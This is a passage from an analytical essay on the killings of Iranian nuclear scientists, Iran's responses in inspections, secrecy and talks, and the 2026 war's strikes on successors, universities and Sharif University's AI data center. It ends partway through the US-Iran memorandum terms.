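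A hypothetical example shows how much a few such cases matter. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people on Israel's first list were still doing weapons work and 40 had stopped. If all eleven victims came from the 60, scientists who continued had about an 18 percent risk of being killed, and those who had stopped had none. If three of the eleven had already stopped, the risks were about 13 percent (8 in 60) and 8 percent (3 in 40). Stopping would then have reduced the risk by only about 6 percentage points, about a third of the reduction in the first case.

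Tehranchi ran a university system, and a neighbor could easily have thought that he had moved on from his pre-2003 work. The Institute believes that he was still helping SPND recruit and buy equipment through the university. If so, he was still part of the weapons effort when Israel killed him. But the 2003 plan deliberately put weapons expertise in universities, so a scientist cannot show that he has quit by taking a teaching job. He also does not know what evidence Israel holds against him or what would clear him. Podvig wondered where such a campaign would end, and whether the attacker would eventually kill physics students. None of the eleven was a student or a recent recruit, and the youngest was in his forties, but a lecturer at Shahid Beheshti who had just lost five colleagues might still have felt at risk.

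Quitting also did not protect scientists from attacks on their neighbors. The baby in the Professors' Complex had no part in the nuclear program, and a physicist who had quit could have lived on the same staircase. This danger may have made the threat more frightening, because families were at risk too, but it also made quitting a less reliable way to stay safe.

Israel's offer was to individuals, and Iran's government could not accept it for them. During the war, Washington offered the government an end to all sanctions if Iran gave up its enrichment plants and its support for allied militias, but Tehran refused. Israel stopped on 24 June, when it agreed to an American ceasefire proposal. Its foreign ministry says in JUSTICE that the operation ended once it had achieved its objectives. Iran had conceded nothing on its nuclear program by then. Iran's leaders could see that Israel was willing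 to stop, which counts against the idea that it would fight until the government fell. But, as in 2012, they could not tell what they would have to do to keep the killings from starting again.

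## Iran's response after June 2025 in inspections, secrecy and talks

After the ceasefire of 24 June 2025, Iran shut out the IAEA's inspectors and moved its surviving nuclear scientists into hiding. Both steps made it harder to check any agreement about its nuclear program. Yet Iran's leaders said they still wanted one, and by early 2026 they were negotiating with Washington again. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, during those talks.

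### What Iran's leaders said Israel wanted

Iran International's *Iran nuclear dispute entirely based on fabricated Israeli data, official says* (2025) quotes Eslami, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization, on 12 August calling Israel's allegations "nothing but an attempt to stop our peaceful nuclear program." Stopping the program would mean permanently denying Iran a whole field, a much broader aim than the one Israel's ambassador to France had described when he said the scientists were killed for making a weapon. Netanyahu had given Eslami some grounds for his view on 13 June, when he said the strikes would "eliminate" Iran's nuclear and missile program, according to Davenport's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025).

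In an interview that aired on 7 July, President Masoud Pezeshkian told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson that a deal was possible, then asked how Iran could be sure that in the middle of talks "the Israeli regime will not be permitted to attack" again. His wording implied that the United States could restrain Israel if it chose to, so his doubts were more about American promises than Israeli aims.

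The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, suggested that the attack had ruined a deal. On 26 June he said the United States had "betrayed diplomacy mid-negotiation," and on 8 July he wrote in the Financial Times that the negotiators had been on the "cusp of a historic breakthrough." If so, Israel may have attacked partly to prevent an agreement, the motive that Rouhani's government had seen in Fakhrizadeh's death. But the two sides had not settled whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. Tehran also had not formally answered the latest American proposal, according to *What Do the Israeli Strikes Mean for Iran’s Nuclear Program?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS on the day of the attack.

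In an address in late June, Khamenei claimed victory and said the strikes on the nuclear sites could not achieve "anything significant." Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, thought the Americans wanted submission. He told Frontline in Tehran that September that Trump's call for surrender showed that Trump did not know Iranians, and that there was "no possibility or chance" of surrender.

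These officials disagreed about whether the attackers wanted to end Iran's nuclear work, stop a deal or make Iran submit. None of these statements accused Israel of trying to overthrow the government, although Israel had killed the heads of the armed forces and Netanyahu had called on Iranians to stand up to the regime. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* concludes that the regime could reasonably have seen this as a threat to its existence. But Pezeshkian and Araghchi were trying to keep talks possible, and saying that the attackers wanted to remove them from power would have undercut that effort. Their public statements are therefore weak evidence of what they believed.

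### A law that required an assurance

During the war, members of parliament drafted a bill to take Iran out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept IAEA inspections. On 25 June, a day after the ceasefire, they instead took the milder step of suspending cooperation with the IAEA, by 221 votes to none with one abstention. Pezeshkian put the law into effect on 2 July, and the agency's inspectors left two days later. According to the Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA*, the law bans new surveillance cameras, inspectors' access and reporting to the agency.

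According to Iran's state news agency, IRNA (2025), the law also set conditions for ending the suspension. One was respect for Iran's sovereignty and the security of its "nuclear facilities and nuclear scientists," as judged by the Supreme National Security Council. Another was recognition of Iran's right to enrich uranium. The bill cited the article of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that lets a state suspend a treaty when another party seriously breaks it. That argument could apply to the United States, which belongs to the NPT, but not to Israel, which has never joined.

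In effect, Iran was withholding inspections until it received an assurance that the killings would stop. The IAEA could not protect anyone, and only Israel and the United States could promise not to attack. Iran was punishing the agency to put pressure on those two governments, which wanted the inspections. This gave them a reason to offer the assurance, but also a reason to suspect that Iran had secretly resumed weapons work.

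Because Iran's own council would decide when the scientists were safe, its leaders could make the condition as strict or as loose as they wished. Araghchi used this flexibility at once. On 3 July he wrote that Iran remained committed to the NPT and would channel its cooperation through the council "for obvious safety and security reasons," according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025). Later that month he said Iran still planned to work with the agency but warned that entering the bombed sites was dangerous, as JURIST's *Iran to cooperate with UN nuclear watchdog despite security concerns* reported. The German broadcaster DW noted that experts had feared Iran would end cooperation altogether or leave the treaty. Grossi had also suggested in late June that the law might be compatible with the agency's work. Yet his inspectors had not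 returned to the bombed sites by the time the war resumed.

### The dispute over who gave Israel the names

Iranian officials had accused the IAEA of exposing their scientists since at least 2011, when Abbasi-Davani did so. Their accusations became more specific after his death in June 2025. On 5 July, an adviser to the speaker of parliament told Lebanese television that Grossi had "betrayed his mandate" and shared scientists' names with Israel, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). Iran's consul general in India claimed that agency staff had also systematically leaked addresses, and that this made the killing of 16 scientists and researchers possible, according to Singh's *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths* (2025).

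Iran claimed to hold documents showing that Grossi had passed Israel the names of scientists and details of their research, according to Fair Observer, an online magazine. But Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reports that the papers Iran had released by then were mainly the personal correspondence of Israel's envoy to the agency and did not appear to deal directly with Grossi.

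On 2 July the agency responded to the law but not to the accusation. It said it was "aware of these reports" and was waiting for official information from Iran, according to The Financial Express' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog*. Iran also had other complaints. The agency's board of member states had declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel attacked, and Tehran said this had given Israel a justification. Pezeshkian told the French president on 30 June that Iran no longer trusted the agency, mainly because it had not condemned the attacks. But Grossi had told the Security Council ten days earlier that "armed attacks on nuclear facilities should never take place."

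Israel did not need a leak from the IAEA to learn most of the names, because most of the men it says it chose to kill were already on public sanctions lists and it had the stolen nuclear archive. An inspector who interviews a physicist learns his name and his work but has no obvious reason to learn where he lives. Still, it would be almost impossible to prove that nobody at the IAEA ever passed on a name.

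Iran also blamed one of its own scientists. On 6 August it hanged Rouzbeh Vadi, who had worked at one of its most sensitive nuclear sites, on the charge that he had passed Israel information that helped it kill his colleagues. Iran had tortured innocent men into confessing to the earlier killings, and neither Israel Hayom nor the other outlets that repeated the charge against Vadi offered independent evidence. It may still be true, since Israel must have had sources inside the program or close to it. If it is, Iran has less reason to think the agency was the source.

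Vadi's execution probably made inspections harder too. Scientists could expect Israel to attack them if they worked on weapons, and Iran to hang them if it suspected them of talking to Israel. Anyone the government asked to meet a foreign inspector would have reason to fear later being accused of spying for it.

Iran also began to expose people. After the war, its intelligence minister said that documents taken from Israel revealed the identities of 189 Israeli "nuclear and military experts." Ynetnews, in *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files*, could not verify the claim. Whether or not it was true, Iran was showing that it too could single people out for their expertise.

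### Moving the scientists out of sight

Most public information about Iran's protective measures comes from an article by Swan and Nuki in The Telegraph on 9 August 2025. Iran International, the Bosnian newspaper Avaz and several Israeli outlets repeated its claims, which made them look better supported than they were. The claims come from different people with different interests.

| Claim | Who made it | How far to trust it |
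|---|---|---|
| Most surviving scientists have left home and live in safe houses with their families | One unnamed senior Iranian official | Likely after June, but with no second source |
| People with no link to the nuclear program have replaced them as university teachers | The same official | Plausible, though the official had reason to present the universities as civilian |
| Several agencies now protect them, where one Revolutionary Guards unit did before | The same official | Plausible, and it suggests that Iran suspected its own guards |
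| Each key scientist has at least one deputy | Israeli sources | Plausible, but it also supports an Israeli case for more attacks |
| Survivors have taken over dead colleagues' weapons work at SPND | Israeli sources | A fear, by their own account |

The official added that Iran had asked the scientists whether they still trusted their bodyguards. Some said no and received new ones. The question is unsurprising from a government that had just executed one of its own scientists for betraying others.

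Replacing the teachers partly undid the 2003 plan to place weapons specialists in universities. It may protect students and colleagues, but it also separates the specialists from the people they would train, so the program may lose some of their tacit knowledge even if they survive. Deputies reduce that risk by spreading the knowledge, but each one is another person Iran has to trust and Israel may attack.

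A scientist in a safe house also has trouble accepting Israel's offer to spare those who stop, because he depends on the state for protection, cannot easily look for other work, and has no safe way to show Israel that he has left. Danny Citrinowicz, a former Israeli military intelligence officer who specialized in Iran, told The Telegraph that the surviving scientists remained determined to support the regime after seeing their colleagues die. He expected Israel to kill or threaten every scientist involved in nuclear matters. Citrinowicz was retired and did not set policy, but his prediction would have given a scientist in hiding little assurance, because it covered nuclear work in general.

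### Why hiding scientists makes a deal harder to check

Any nuclear deal has to let the other side check whether Iran is keeping it. For enriched uranium, inspectors can do much of this with instruments, by weighing the material, measuring its enrichment, and sealing or filming the places that hold it.

Weaponization leaves fewer traces. The work that American and Israeli intelligence thought they had detected in 2024 was computer modeling, metallurgical research and work with conventional explosives, all of which can be done in ordinary buildings and have other uses. To judge what such work is for, inspectors need to know who is doing it. They ask for names, interview people separately, and check each account against the others and against documents.

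But Iran has to expect that any list of scientists it gives inspectors may reach Israel through a leak, a theft or the agency's own published reports. That would put them in more danger, so Iran has a reason to hide them even if they are doing nothing forbidden. Without interviews, the agency cannot rule out weapons work. The governments that most fear a bomb then become more suspicious and more inclined to attack, which gives Iran a stronger reason to hide its scientists.

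A hypothetical example shows how much information inspectors lose when a state's scientists have been killed. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state is secretly working on a bomb. A state that is doing so would refuse interviews 90 percent of the time, while in quiet times a state with nothing to hide might refuse only 20 percent of the time. A refusal then raises the inspector's estimate to about 66 percent (0.27 / 0.41). After an enemy has killed scientists in their homes, the innocent state might refuse 80 percent of the time, so a refusal raises the estimate only to about 33 percent (0.27 / 0.83). The overall chance of a refusal also rises from 41 to 83 percent. An observer who ignored the killings when interpreting a refusal would think a weapons program twice as likely as the evidence suggests.

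In late 2025 Grossi could still say, based on inspections before the war, that there had been no credible information of a weapon in development. In March 2026 he told Frontline that the agency had lost "the necessary continuity of knowledge" to confirm that everything in Iran was peaceful. He would not say how far Iran was from a weapon, and said that nobody can have evidence without access to places and answers to questions.

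Iran faces the same difficulty with its uranium, because Israel can bomb any storage site that Iran reveals. On 16 June 2025 Iran told the agency it was taking "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, which may have meant moving some of it. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* suggested that troops from a Gulf state, China or Brazil could guard the storage site, so that an attack would risk killing them. But foreign troops can't easily protect several dozen physicists and their families as they go about their lives.

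Inspectors could rely more on measurements and less on people, or interview scientists without recording their names. In anonymous interviews, inspectors would still see the scientists' faces, so Iran would have to trust the agency not to identify them. The agency would also find it harder to tell whether it had met the right people. By November 2026 the agency still could not verify even Iran's nuclear material, including a stockpile of 441 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

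### The argument over building a bomb

Public support in Iran for building nuclear weapons seems to have grown after the attacks. At a funeral for victims of the Israeli strikes, a brother of Seddighi Saber called on Khamenei to leave the NPT and rethink Iran's position on the bomb. He argued that Iran could have had one within two years if it had wanted to, and that its enemies had begun killing its scientists because it had chosen the peaceful path.

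The government did not adopt his position. Larijani told Frontline in September that pursuing nuclear weapons was not the Islamic Republic's policy. Araghchi said on 23 June that the American attacks had "called into question the effectiveness" of the NPT, but Iran stayed in the treaty.

Iranians were already debating whether to build a bomb before the war. In January 2024 Eslami said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence without one. The following month, one of his predecessors compared the program to a car for which Iran had made all the parts. That April, after Iran and Israel had begun attacking each other directly, the Revolutionary Guards officer in charge of defending nuclear sites warned that Iran would reconsider its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked the sites. Members of parliament and an adviser to Khamenei later made similar threats, and even some reformists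 were sympathetic.

By October 2024, when an Israeli strike on the nuclear sites looked more likely than it had in the spring, Iranian officials had almost stopped threatening to change nuclear doctrine. Only 39 of the 290 members of parliament called for such a change. Eric Brewer, a former American official, infers in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* that Tehran had come to think its threats invited an attack. The threats also risked forcing Iran to carry them out or back down.

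Scholars already disagreed about whether being a threshold state makes a country safer. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued that the ability to build a bomb can deter attack if a state can make fissile material, has much at stake and is not clearly set on getting a weapon. Brewer thinks Iran arguably met all three conditions, and Israel attacked anyway. Whitlark and Rupal Mehta had argued that the ability brings more danger than benefit because it attracts pressure and preventive attack.

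Brewer attributes the failure to the weakness of Iran's other defenses. Iran had relied on allied militias, missiles and its nuclear option. In 2024 the militias lost much of their strength, Iran's missile attacks on Israel did little damage, and Israel destroyed equipment that Iran needed to make more missiles. Iran then relied more on its nuclear option. Brewer concludes that the program was advanced enough to worry Iran's enemies but vulnerable enough that they were tempted to attack it. He says Israel probably doubted that Iran would carry out its threats and trusted its own intelligence to notice if it did. The Biden administration had also urged Israel not to attack the nuclear sites, while the Trump administration was willing to let it.

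Iran had said, in effect, that it would build a bomb if Israel attacked its nuclear sites. Such a threat deters only if the state can still build one after the attack. By killing weapons specialists in the first hours, Israel reduced Iran's ability to carry out the threat. An attacker with limited aims would have had as much reason to do this as one with unlimited aims.

Iran did not visibly carry out its threat. Analysts working with Frontline found no sign before the 2026 war that Iran had dug out its uranium or begun large-scale rebuilding at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan. But they saw Iran fortifying and extending an underground site near Natanz that inspectors had never entered, and a missile specialist told Frontline that Iran had rebuilt the missile factories hit in June. A government that feared another war and had postponed a decision on the bomb would probably have acted this way, but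 so would one that had decided to build a bomb and was waiting for a safer time. Israeli intelligence had penetrated the program so thoroughly that a rushed effort might well have brought another attack.

Earlier strikes on nuclear programs do not show whether the June 2025 attacks made an Iranian bomb more likely. The CSIS analysts note that Syria's program ended after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, while Iraq stepped up its weapons work after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Iran in 2025 knew far more about making weapons-grade uranium than either country had, and it also had far more to lose from another war.

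### Talks with Washington before the 2026 war

Iran remained open to negotiation after Israel killed its scientists. On 2 July 2025, the day the suspension law took effect, Araghchi said "the doors of diplomacy will never slam shut," though he thought talks might take time to resume. Five days later, Pezeshkian said Iran would not attack the United States if the United States did not attack Iran. Trump was less consistent, suggesting within days of the ceasefire that talks would resume the following week but also saying he did not think an agreement was necessary.

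Enrichment divided Washington and Tehran, as it had before the war. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, said on 25 June that it was "the redline." He wanted Iran to follow the United Arab Emirates, which runs nuclear reactors but has given up enriching its own uranium. The new Iranian law required recognition of Iran's right to enrich. Washington wanted Iran to permanently give up a capability it had spent two decades building, and agreeing soon after the bombing would have looked like surrender. This dispute could have blocked a deal even if no scientist had been killed.

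The Arms Control Association proposed an interim bargain that included assurances against attack. The United States would promise not to strike Iran or support Israeli strikes as long as inspectors could return and count the uranium. Iran would suspend enrichment while they did so, without giving up its claim to resume, and the UN Security Council would endorse the arrangement. This would have answered Pezeshkian's question about what Washington would allow Israel to do. But the Security Council had also endorsed the 2015 deal, and Trump still left it. The American promise would not have bound Israel either, although Israel would have found large attacks on deeply buried sites much harder without American support.

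By early 2026 Iran and the United States were negotiating again, under heavy pressure. Iran's security forces had killed thousands of people while putting down protests, and the United States had sent a large force to the region. Trump said he preferred diplomacy but would never let Iran have a nuclear weapon. In the talks Iran offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium, according to Salem and Shalev's CNN report *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe*. In March, after the war had begun, Araghchi described this to CBS News as "a big offer, a big concession" meant to prove that Iran had never wanted nuclear weapons.

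Diluting means mixing the uranium with less enriched uranium. To bring 400 kg at 60 percent down to 5 percent, Iran would have to blend in about 5.1 tonnes of natural uranium. That would produce about 5.5 tonnes of material fit for reactor fuel, which Iran would have to enrich again before it could make a bomb. Before June 2025 it could have done so fairly quickly. Afterwards most of its known centrifuges were probably wrecked, so dilution would have removed its quickest route to a weapon until it rebuilt them. The uranium was also one of the few things Iran could still bargain with.

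The offer would also have avoided part of the inspection problem, because inspectors can verify dilution by measuring the uranium, without meeting any weapons scientists. Iran would still have had to dig up the material and show where it was, but its scientists could have stayed hidden. Weapons designers are of little use to a state without highly enriched uranium, so verified dilution would have addressed much of the fear that Israel gave as its reason for killing them.

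Araghchi made his claim after the war had started, when he wanted Iran to look like the side that had tried for peace. The size of the concession depends on how low Iran would have taken the enrichment, how soon, and what it wanted in return. Iran may also have hoped to buy time. Even so, eight months after it lost more nuclear scientists than in all the earlier attacks combined, it was still offering to give up something valuable in exchange for a deal. Its leaders evidently thought Washington might accept terms and stop, or at least that it was worth making the offer to find out.

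As in 2013 and 2021, Iran was bargaining with the United States, not Israel. But this time the United States had itself bombed Iran, so Iran could no longer treat it only as a country that might restrain Israel. Araghchi had said in June that attacking during negotiations made a deal "far more complex and complicated," a problem that a change in Israeli policy alone would not solve. The United States and Israel attacked in late February 2026, while the talks were still under way, and killed Khamenei, who had given Pezeshkian room to negotiate.

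## The 2026 war and the attacks on universities and successors

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and fought until a ceasefire on 8 April. In June 2025 Israel had picked about a dozen senior men as targets from a list of 100 scientists. In 2026 the attacks reached less senior people, and the attackers also bombed university laboratories, a vaccine institute and the data center behind Iran's national AI platform.

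### From chiefs to junior staff

Salem and Shalev report that the first strikes killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, the chairman of SPND. SPND had lost its founder, Fakhrizadeh, and its chairman to attacks in little more than five years.

On 28 March airstrikes on Borujerd, in western Iran, killed SPND's head of research, Ali Fouladvand, and members of his family. According to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026), he had survived an attack in June 2025 that killed his wife, and the United States had sanctioned him that October. Iranian media called him "an ordinary citizen." He may have been one of the scientists whom Iran moved into hiding after the first war.

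Unlike Jabal Amelian and Fouladvand, Mohammad Reza Kia apparently did not hold the kind of post that Israel had attacked before. Mourners in the northern town of Asara buried him in late March as a "martyr of the imposed war," and his mother said he had died in an attack. Salem and Shalev could find out only that he had been a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering at Amirkabir University of Technology from 2010 to 2017 and had written a few papers. Another young victim was Mahsa Taheri, a 32-year-old missile scientist described in *32-year-old Iranian scientist who was identified by DNA* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's English-language state broadcaster. Neither account establishes that the attackers singled out Kia or Taheri, who may have died because they happened to be where a strike hit.

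An Israeli security source told CNN, however, that junior people were also targets. The source listed scientists, libraries, archives and chemical laboratories, "and also the ranks that could replace them," and said the goal was "to cut off all the roots." The source said Israel was even bombing iron and steel plants that were not directly part of Iran's military industry, because they might one day help the country rebuild.

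### Why attacks on successors suggest permanent denial

Killing a program's chief does the most immediate damage, so an attacker who wants only a few years' delay has good reason to do it. An attacker who kills the people below the chief usually has longer-term aims.

Suppose a program has a chief, a deputy who would need two years to learn the chief's job and a recent graduate who would need eight. Killing only the chief delays the program by two years. Killing only the deputy causes no delay while the chief is alive. Killing both delays it by eight years, and killing all three delays it by however long it takes to train someone from scratch. An attacker who needs two years for sanctions or talks to work gains nothing by killing the successors too, so one who does cares whether the program can recover in the 2030s.

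Killing a successor can change an observer's estimate of the attacker's aims much more than killing a chief. Suppose the observer initially thinks the attacker is equally likely to want delay or permanent denial. If attackers who want permanent denial kill chiefs 90 percent of the time and those who want delay do so 60 percent of the time, a chief's death raises the estimated probability of permanent denial from 50 to 60 percent. If the figures for killing successors are 50 and 10 percent, a successor's death raises it to about 83 percent. These rates are invented, but an attacker who wants only delay has less reason to kill successors, because the resulting delay comes mostly in later years.

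Attacking successors also weakens the offer that Israel made to individual scientists in 2025. A weapons designer can stop designing weapons, but someone targeted because he might one day replace the designer can only leave the field or never enter it. The threat may still keep students out of nuclear engineering, but they would have to give up a profession to comply, whereas Israel's ambassador to France said in 2025 that knowing physics was not the reason for the killings.

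The evidence that Israel killed successors as a policy is thin. It rests mainly on one unnamed source, speaking during a war, who may have wanted to frighten Iranian researchers. Kia had left Amirkabir about nine years earlier and could have been an experienced weapons engineer by 2026. An attacker may also kill a deputy to lengthen a delay from two years to eight without wanting it to be permanent. Even a settled policy of killing successors would be evidence of permanent denial, which is compatible with leaving Iran's government in place.

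### Bombed campuses

Strikes hit at least five Iranian universities and the Pasteur Institute, a century-old public health center. Times Higher Education's *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, Middle East Eye, and an Arabic-language investigation by Al Jazeera (2026) give the fullest descriptions.

| Institution | What the strikes hit | Known work or ties |
|---|---|---|
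| Imam Hossein University | Not specified | Close ties to the Revolutionary Guards |
| Shahid Beheshti University | Laser and Plasma Research Institute | Employer of five of the eleven men Israel said it killed for weapons work in 2025 |
| Isfahan University of Technology | A facility long closed to ordinary students, twice | National radar project and Iran's first submarine |
| Iran University of Science and Technology | A satellite laboratory | Satellite development |
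| Sharif University of Technology | Data center, laboratories, a mosque and the Shahid Rezaei Research Institute | US sanctions on the institute over alleged drone work |
| Pasteur Institute | Vaccine laboratories | Public health |

Israel acknowledged the strikes on Imam Hossein University. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that Israel also said it would attack what it called military infrastructure inside academic institutions. Most of the university sites in the table had some military connection, and the leaders of the Amad Plan had moved weapons specialists into universities in 2003. An attacker concerned only with weapons would therefore have had reason to bomb some campus laboratories, but the attack on the Pasteur Institute is much harder to explain this way.

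The Israeli source's list also included libraries, and it is unclear why. Burning a library would do little to stop a bomb, because it holds mostly published work that physicists can read elsewhere. Archives, however, may hold unpublished results of the Amad Plan. The source was describing an attack on weapons knowledge if "libraries" meant such archives, but an attack on Iranian science if it meant ordinary university libraries.

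Iran's science minister, Hossein Simaei Sarraf, said that the war had damaged at least 30 universities, Al Jazeera reports. By July an official in his ministry put the number of damaged scientific and higher education centers at 44 and the losses at about $1.9 billion, according to Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026). These figures come from a government at war. They also count all damage, which could include buildings near another target, so they are a poor guide to how many universities the attackers meant to hit.

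Iran also had an interest in showing that the attacks had failed. Times Higher Education described the Laser and Plasma Research Institute as reduced to rubble, but according to Press TV's *‘Stronger than before’* (2026), it resumed work within days of the 3 April strike. The two accounts could both be accurate if the researchers moved to other rooms, but if the institute lost its lasers, it couldn't do the same research as before.

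### The data center at Sharif University

Sharif University of Technology is Iran's best-known engineering university, and many of its graduates work in technology companies abroad. In an open letter, Sharif University of Technology (2026) said that an American-Israeli airstrike directly hit its Information and Communication Technology Center in the early hours of 6 April and destroyed servers and decades of research data. A News, a Turkish channel, reported that the news agency Fars dated the strike to the evening of 5 April.

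The center housed the main infrastructure for Iran's national AI platform, which the government had launched in early 2025, according to Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran*. The platform gave thousands of other systems and research projects access to AI services. The university's president, Masoud Tajrishi, told Al Jazeera that the center had spent two years training AI models in Persian and served hundreds of Iranian companies. He said the university had developed the technology itself because sanctions kept Iran from getting it abroad.

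Nobody reported any deaths. Sharif was teaching online, and economics professor Mohammed Vesal told the AP that the students had already left (*Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, 2026). He called Sharif "a purely academic institution" and said that all its web services were down. Satellite images that Al Jazeera obtained still showed clear damage to a campus building on 12 June. Tajrishi put the university's losses from the war at about $53 million.

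Neither attacker has publicly explained the strike in detail. Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) relays reports citing Israeli officials who said the target was part of Iran's military research. Those reports suggested that the attackers may have been targeting advanced computers and AI systems linked to defense work, but Israel released no detailed evidence about the buildings it hit. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) notes that the United States, the European Union and Britain had already sanctioned Sharif, accusing it of working with military and nuclear organizations. Vesal's description is therefore open to dispute, though the sanctions do not show what Sharif's servers were used for in April 2026.

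Tajrishi said the enemy attacked because it did not want Iran to have AI technology. If he was right, the aim was to permanently deny Iran a field that has little to do with the nuclear program. The first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said the attackers had used bunker-busting bombs and called this a symbol of "Trump's madness and ignorance." He said bombs could not destroy Iranian knowledge because it was not "contained in concrete." Khamenei had made a similar point in 2012, when he said the nuclear program did not depend on any one person.

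Tajrishi's explanation is possible, but the attackers had other reasons to bomb a data center. Armies use computing for intelligence and to control drones, and Iran had attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain a month earlier, according to Fortune (2026). The strike on Sharif may have been retaliation, an attempt to cut off a service that Iran's forces used, or part of an attack on the drone institute on the same campus. An attacker determined to keep Iran from ever having AI would also have had to stop the people who trained the models, since they could rebuild the center if they could get the equipment. No account of the strike suggests that it was aimed at them.

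By November, Sharif had opened a center that would use AI to reduce energy waste, according to Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026). Such a center could run on modest equipment, so its opening does not show that the university had replaced the servers it lost.

Some Iranian media also saw a campaign against AI researchers. In June, Press TV's *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (2026) described a young researcher's death as part of a decades-long Israeli effort to "decapitate Iran's scientific progress." The allegation is unverified, and Iranian state television had a long record of false accusations about such deaths. But earlier proven assassinations had made it easy for state media to present any scientist's unexplained death as another one, and each such story would make the attacker's aims look broader.

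### How much the attacks set Iran back

Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Fox News that strikes had hit at least 11 sites related to weaponization since 2024. They included SPND's headquarters, two sites for testing explosives, a defense ministry complex in western Tehran, a newly identified site in the northeast of the city and several research universities. Work at these sites covered neutron physics, explosives and metallurgy. Because his count starts in 2024, it includes some damage from before the 2026 war.

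Lamson expected Iran to replace the dead managers and scientists but thought their experience would be hard to replace. He also thought fear of attack might make their successors less willing to join a weapons program, but he called the full impact on Iran's weapons work unclear.

Nicole Grajewski, who studies Iran at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev that if the war stopped, Iran could in theory complete a rapid effort to build a weapon "within one to two years." She thought its uranium and accumulated knowledge would be enough for a gun-type bomb, the simplest kind, which requires less of the explosives expertise Iran had lost. She said that whether Iran built one was "just a matter of political will."

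Before June 2025 the CIA thought Iran could make a crude device in about six months. Compared with Grajewski's estimate, that would mean two wars, the deaths of Iran's leading weapons scientists and the destruction of their laboratories had added between six and eighteen months. The comparison is rough, because the CIA assumed that Iran could use its uranium, much of which was now under rubble, and the two estimates come from different people using different evidence. Still, if Grajewski is right, the attacks delayed a bomb but did not come close to preventing one permanently.

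The attacks may also have made Iranian expertise harder to contain. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned that Iranian nuclear scientists might sell their knowledge to other states or armed groups. She was more worried that uranium would go missing if the government collapsed, and she thought the current risk of nuclear terrorism was low. Scientists whose laboratories have been destroyed and whose colleagues have been killed have more reason to leave the country, and the attacker may then have to worry about where they go.

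### What the scientists' deaths added

Even without the killings of scientists, Iran's leaders had reason to suspect that their enemies wanted to destroy the government. Strikes killed Khamenei in the first hour of the war, and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and the defense minister the same day. In March Israel killed security chief Larijani and the intelligence minister. Trump claimed that month that the campaign had achieved "regime change," according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). An Israeli minister, setting out the war's goals, said that Iranians now had a chance to "regain their freedom," Fox News reported.

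After Khamenei's killing, a scientist's death adds little evidence about whether the attacker's aims were unlimited. Suppose an Iranian official initially sees a 50 percent chance that they were. If an attacker with unlimited aims would kill the supreme leader 80 percent of the time and one with limited aims 10 percent of the time, Khamenei's death raises the estimate to about 89 percent. If the same two kinds of attacker would kill nuclear scientists 90 and 60 percent of the time, the scientists' deaths then raise it only to about 92 percent. Alone, the scientists' deaths would have raised it from 50 to 60 percent.

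The killings of scientists are also evidence of what the attackers expected after the war. A state confident of installing a friendly government in Tehran would have little need to ruin the country's laboratories or kill its young engineers, since the new government could end the weapons program itself. Salem and Shalev describe the United States and Israel as pursuing the campaign against expertise while they looked for a way to wind down the war. Attacks on successors therefore fit an attacker that expected a hostile government to survive and wanted to leave it less able to build a bomb. If so, the attacks were evidence that the aim was to deny Iran a bomb permanently, and weak evidence against the view that the attackers would fight until the government fell.

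That inference is weak, because the attackers may have disagreed about the aim or changed it during the war. The Indian Express' *US-Iran MoU* (2026), an expert's reading of the later agreement, says that Washington's reasons for war had alternated between regime change and ending the nuclear program even before the first strike. An attacker can also hope for a new government while preparing for the old one to survive.

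The attackers' next actions are better evidence of their aims. The United States accepted a ceasefire on 8 April, with the Islamic Republic still in place under Khamenei's son Mojtaba. Iran accepted it two days after the strike on Sharif and eleven days after Fouladvand's death. Neither the killing of the supreme leader nor the attacks on scientists and universities had persuaded Iran's leaders that an agreement with the United States was useless.

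### The June memorandum

Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation at talks in Islamabad in April, and Pakistan and Qatar mediated between the two governments. In June they agreed on a memorandum of understanding, which Trump and Pezeshkian signed on 17 and 18 June respectively, according to The Indian Express. Iran had not officially released its own text when American officials dictated the 14 points to reporters, as CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026) noted. The following terms come from the American version, which Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026) printed in full:

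- Both countries and their allies would end military operations permanently, and neither country would threaten or use force against the other.
- Each would respect the other's sovereignty and stay out of its internal affairs.
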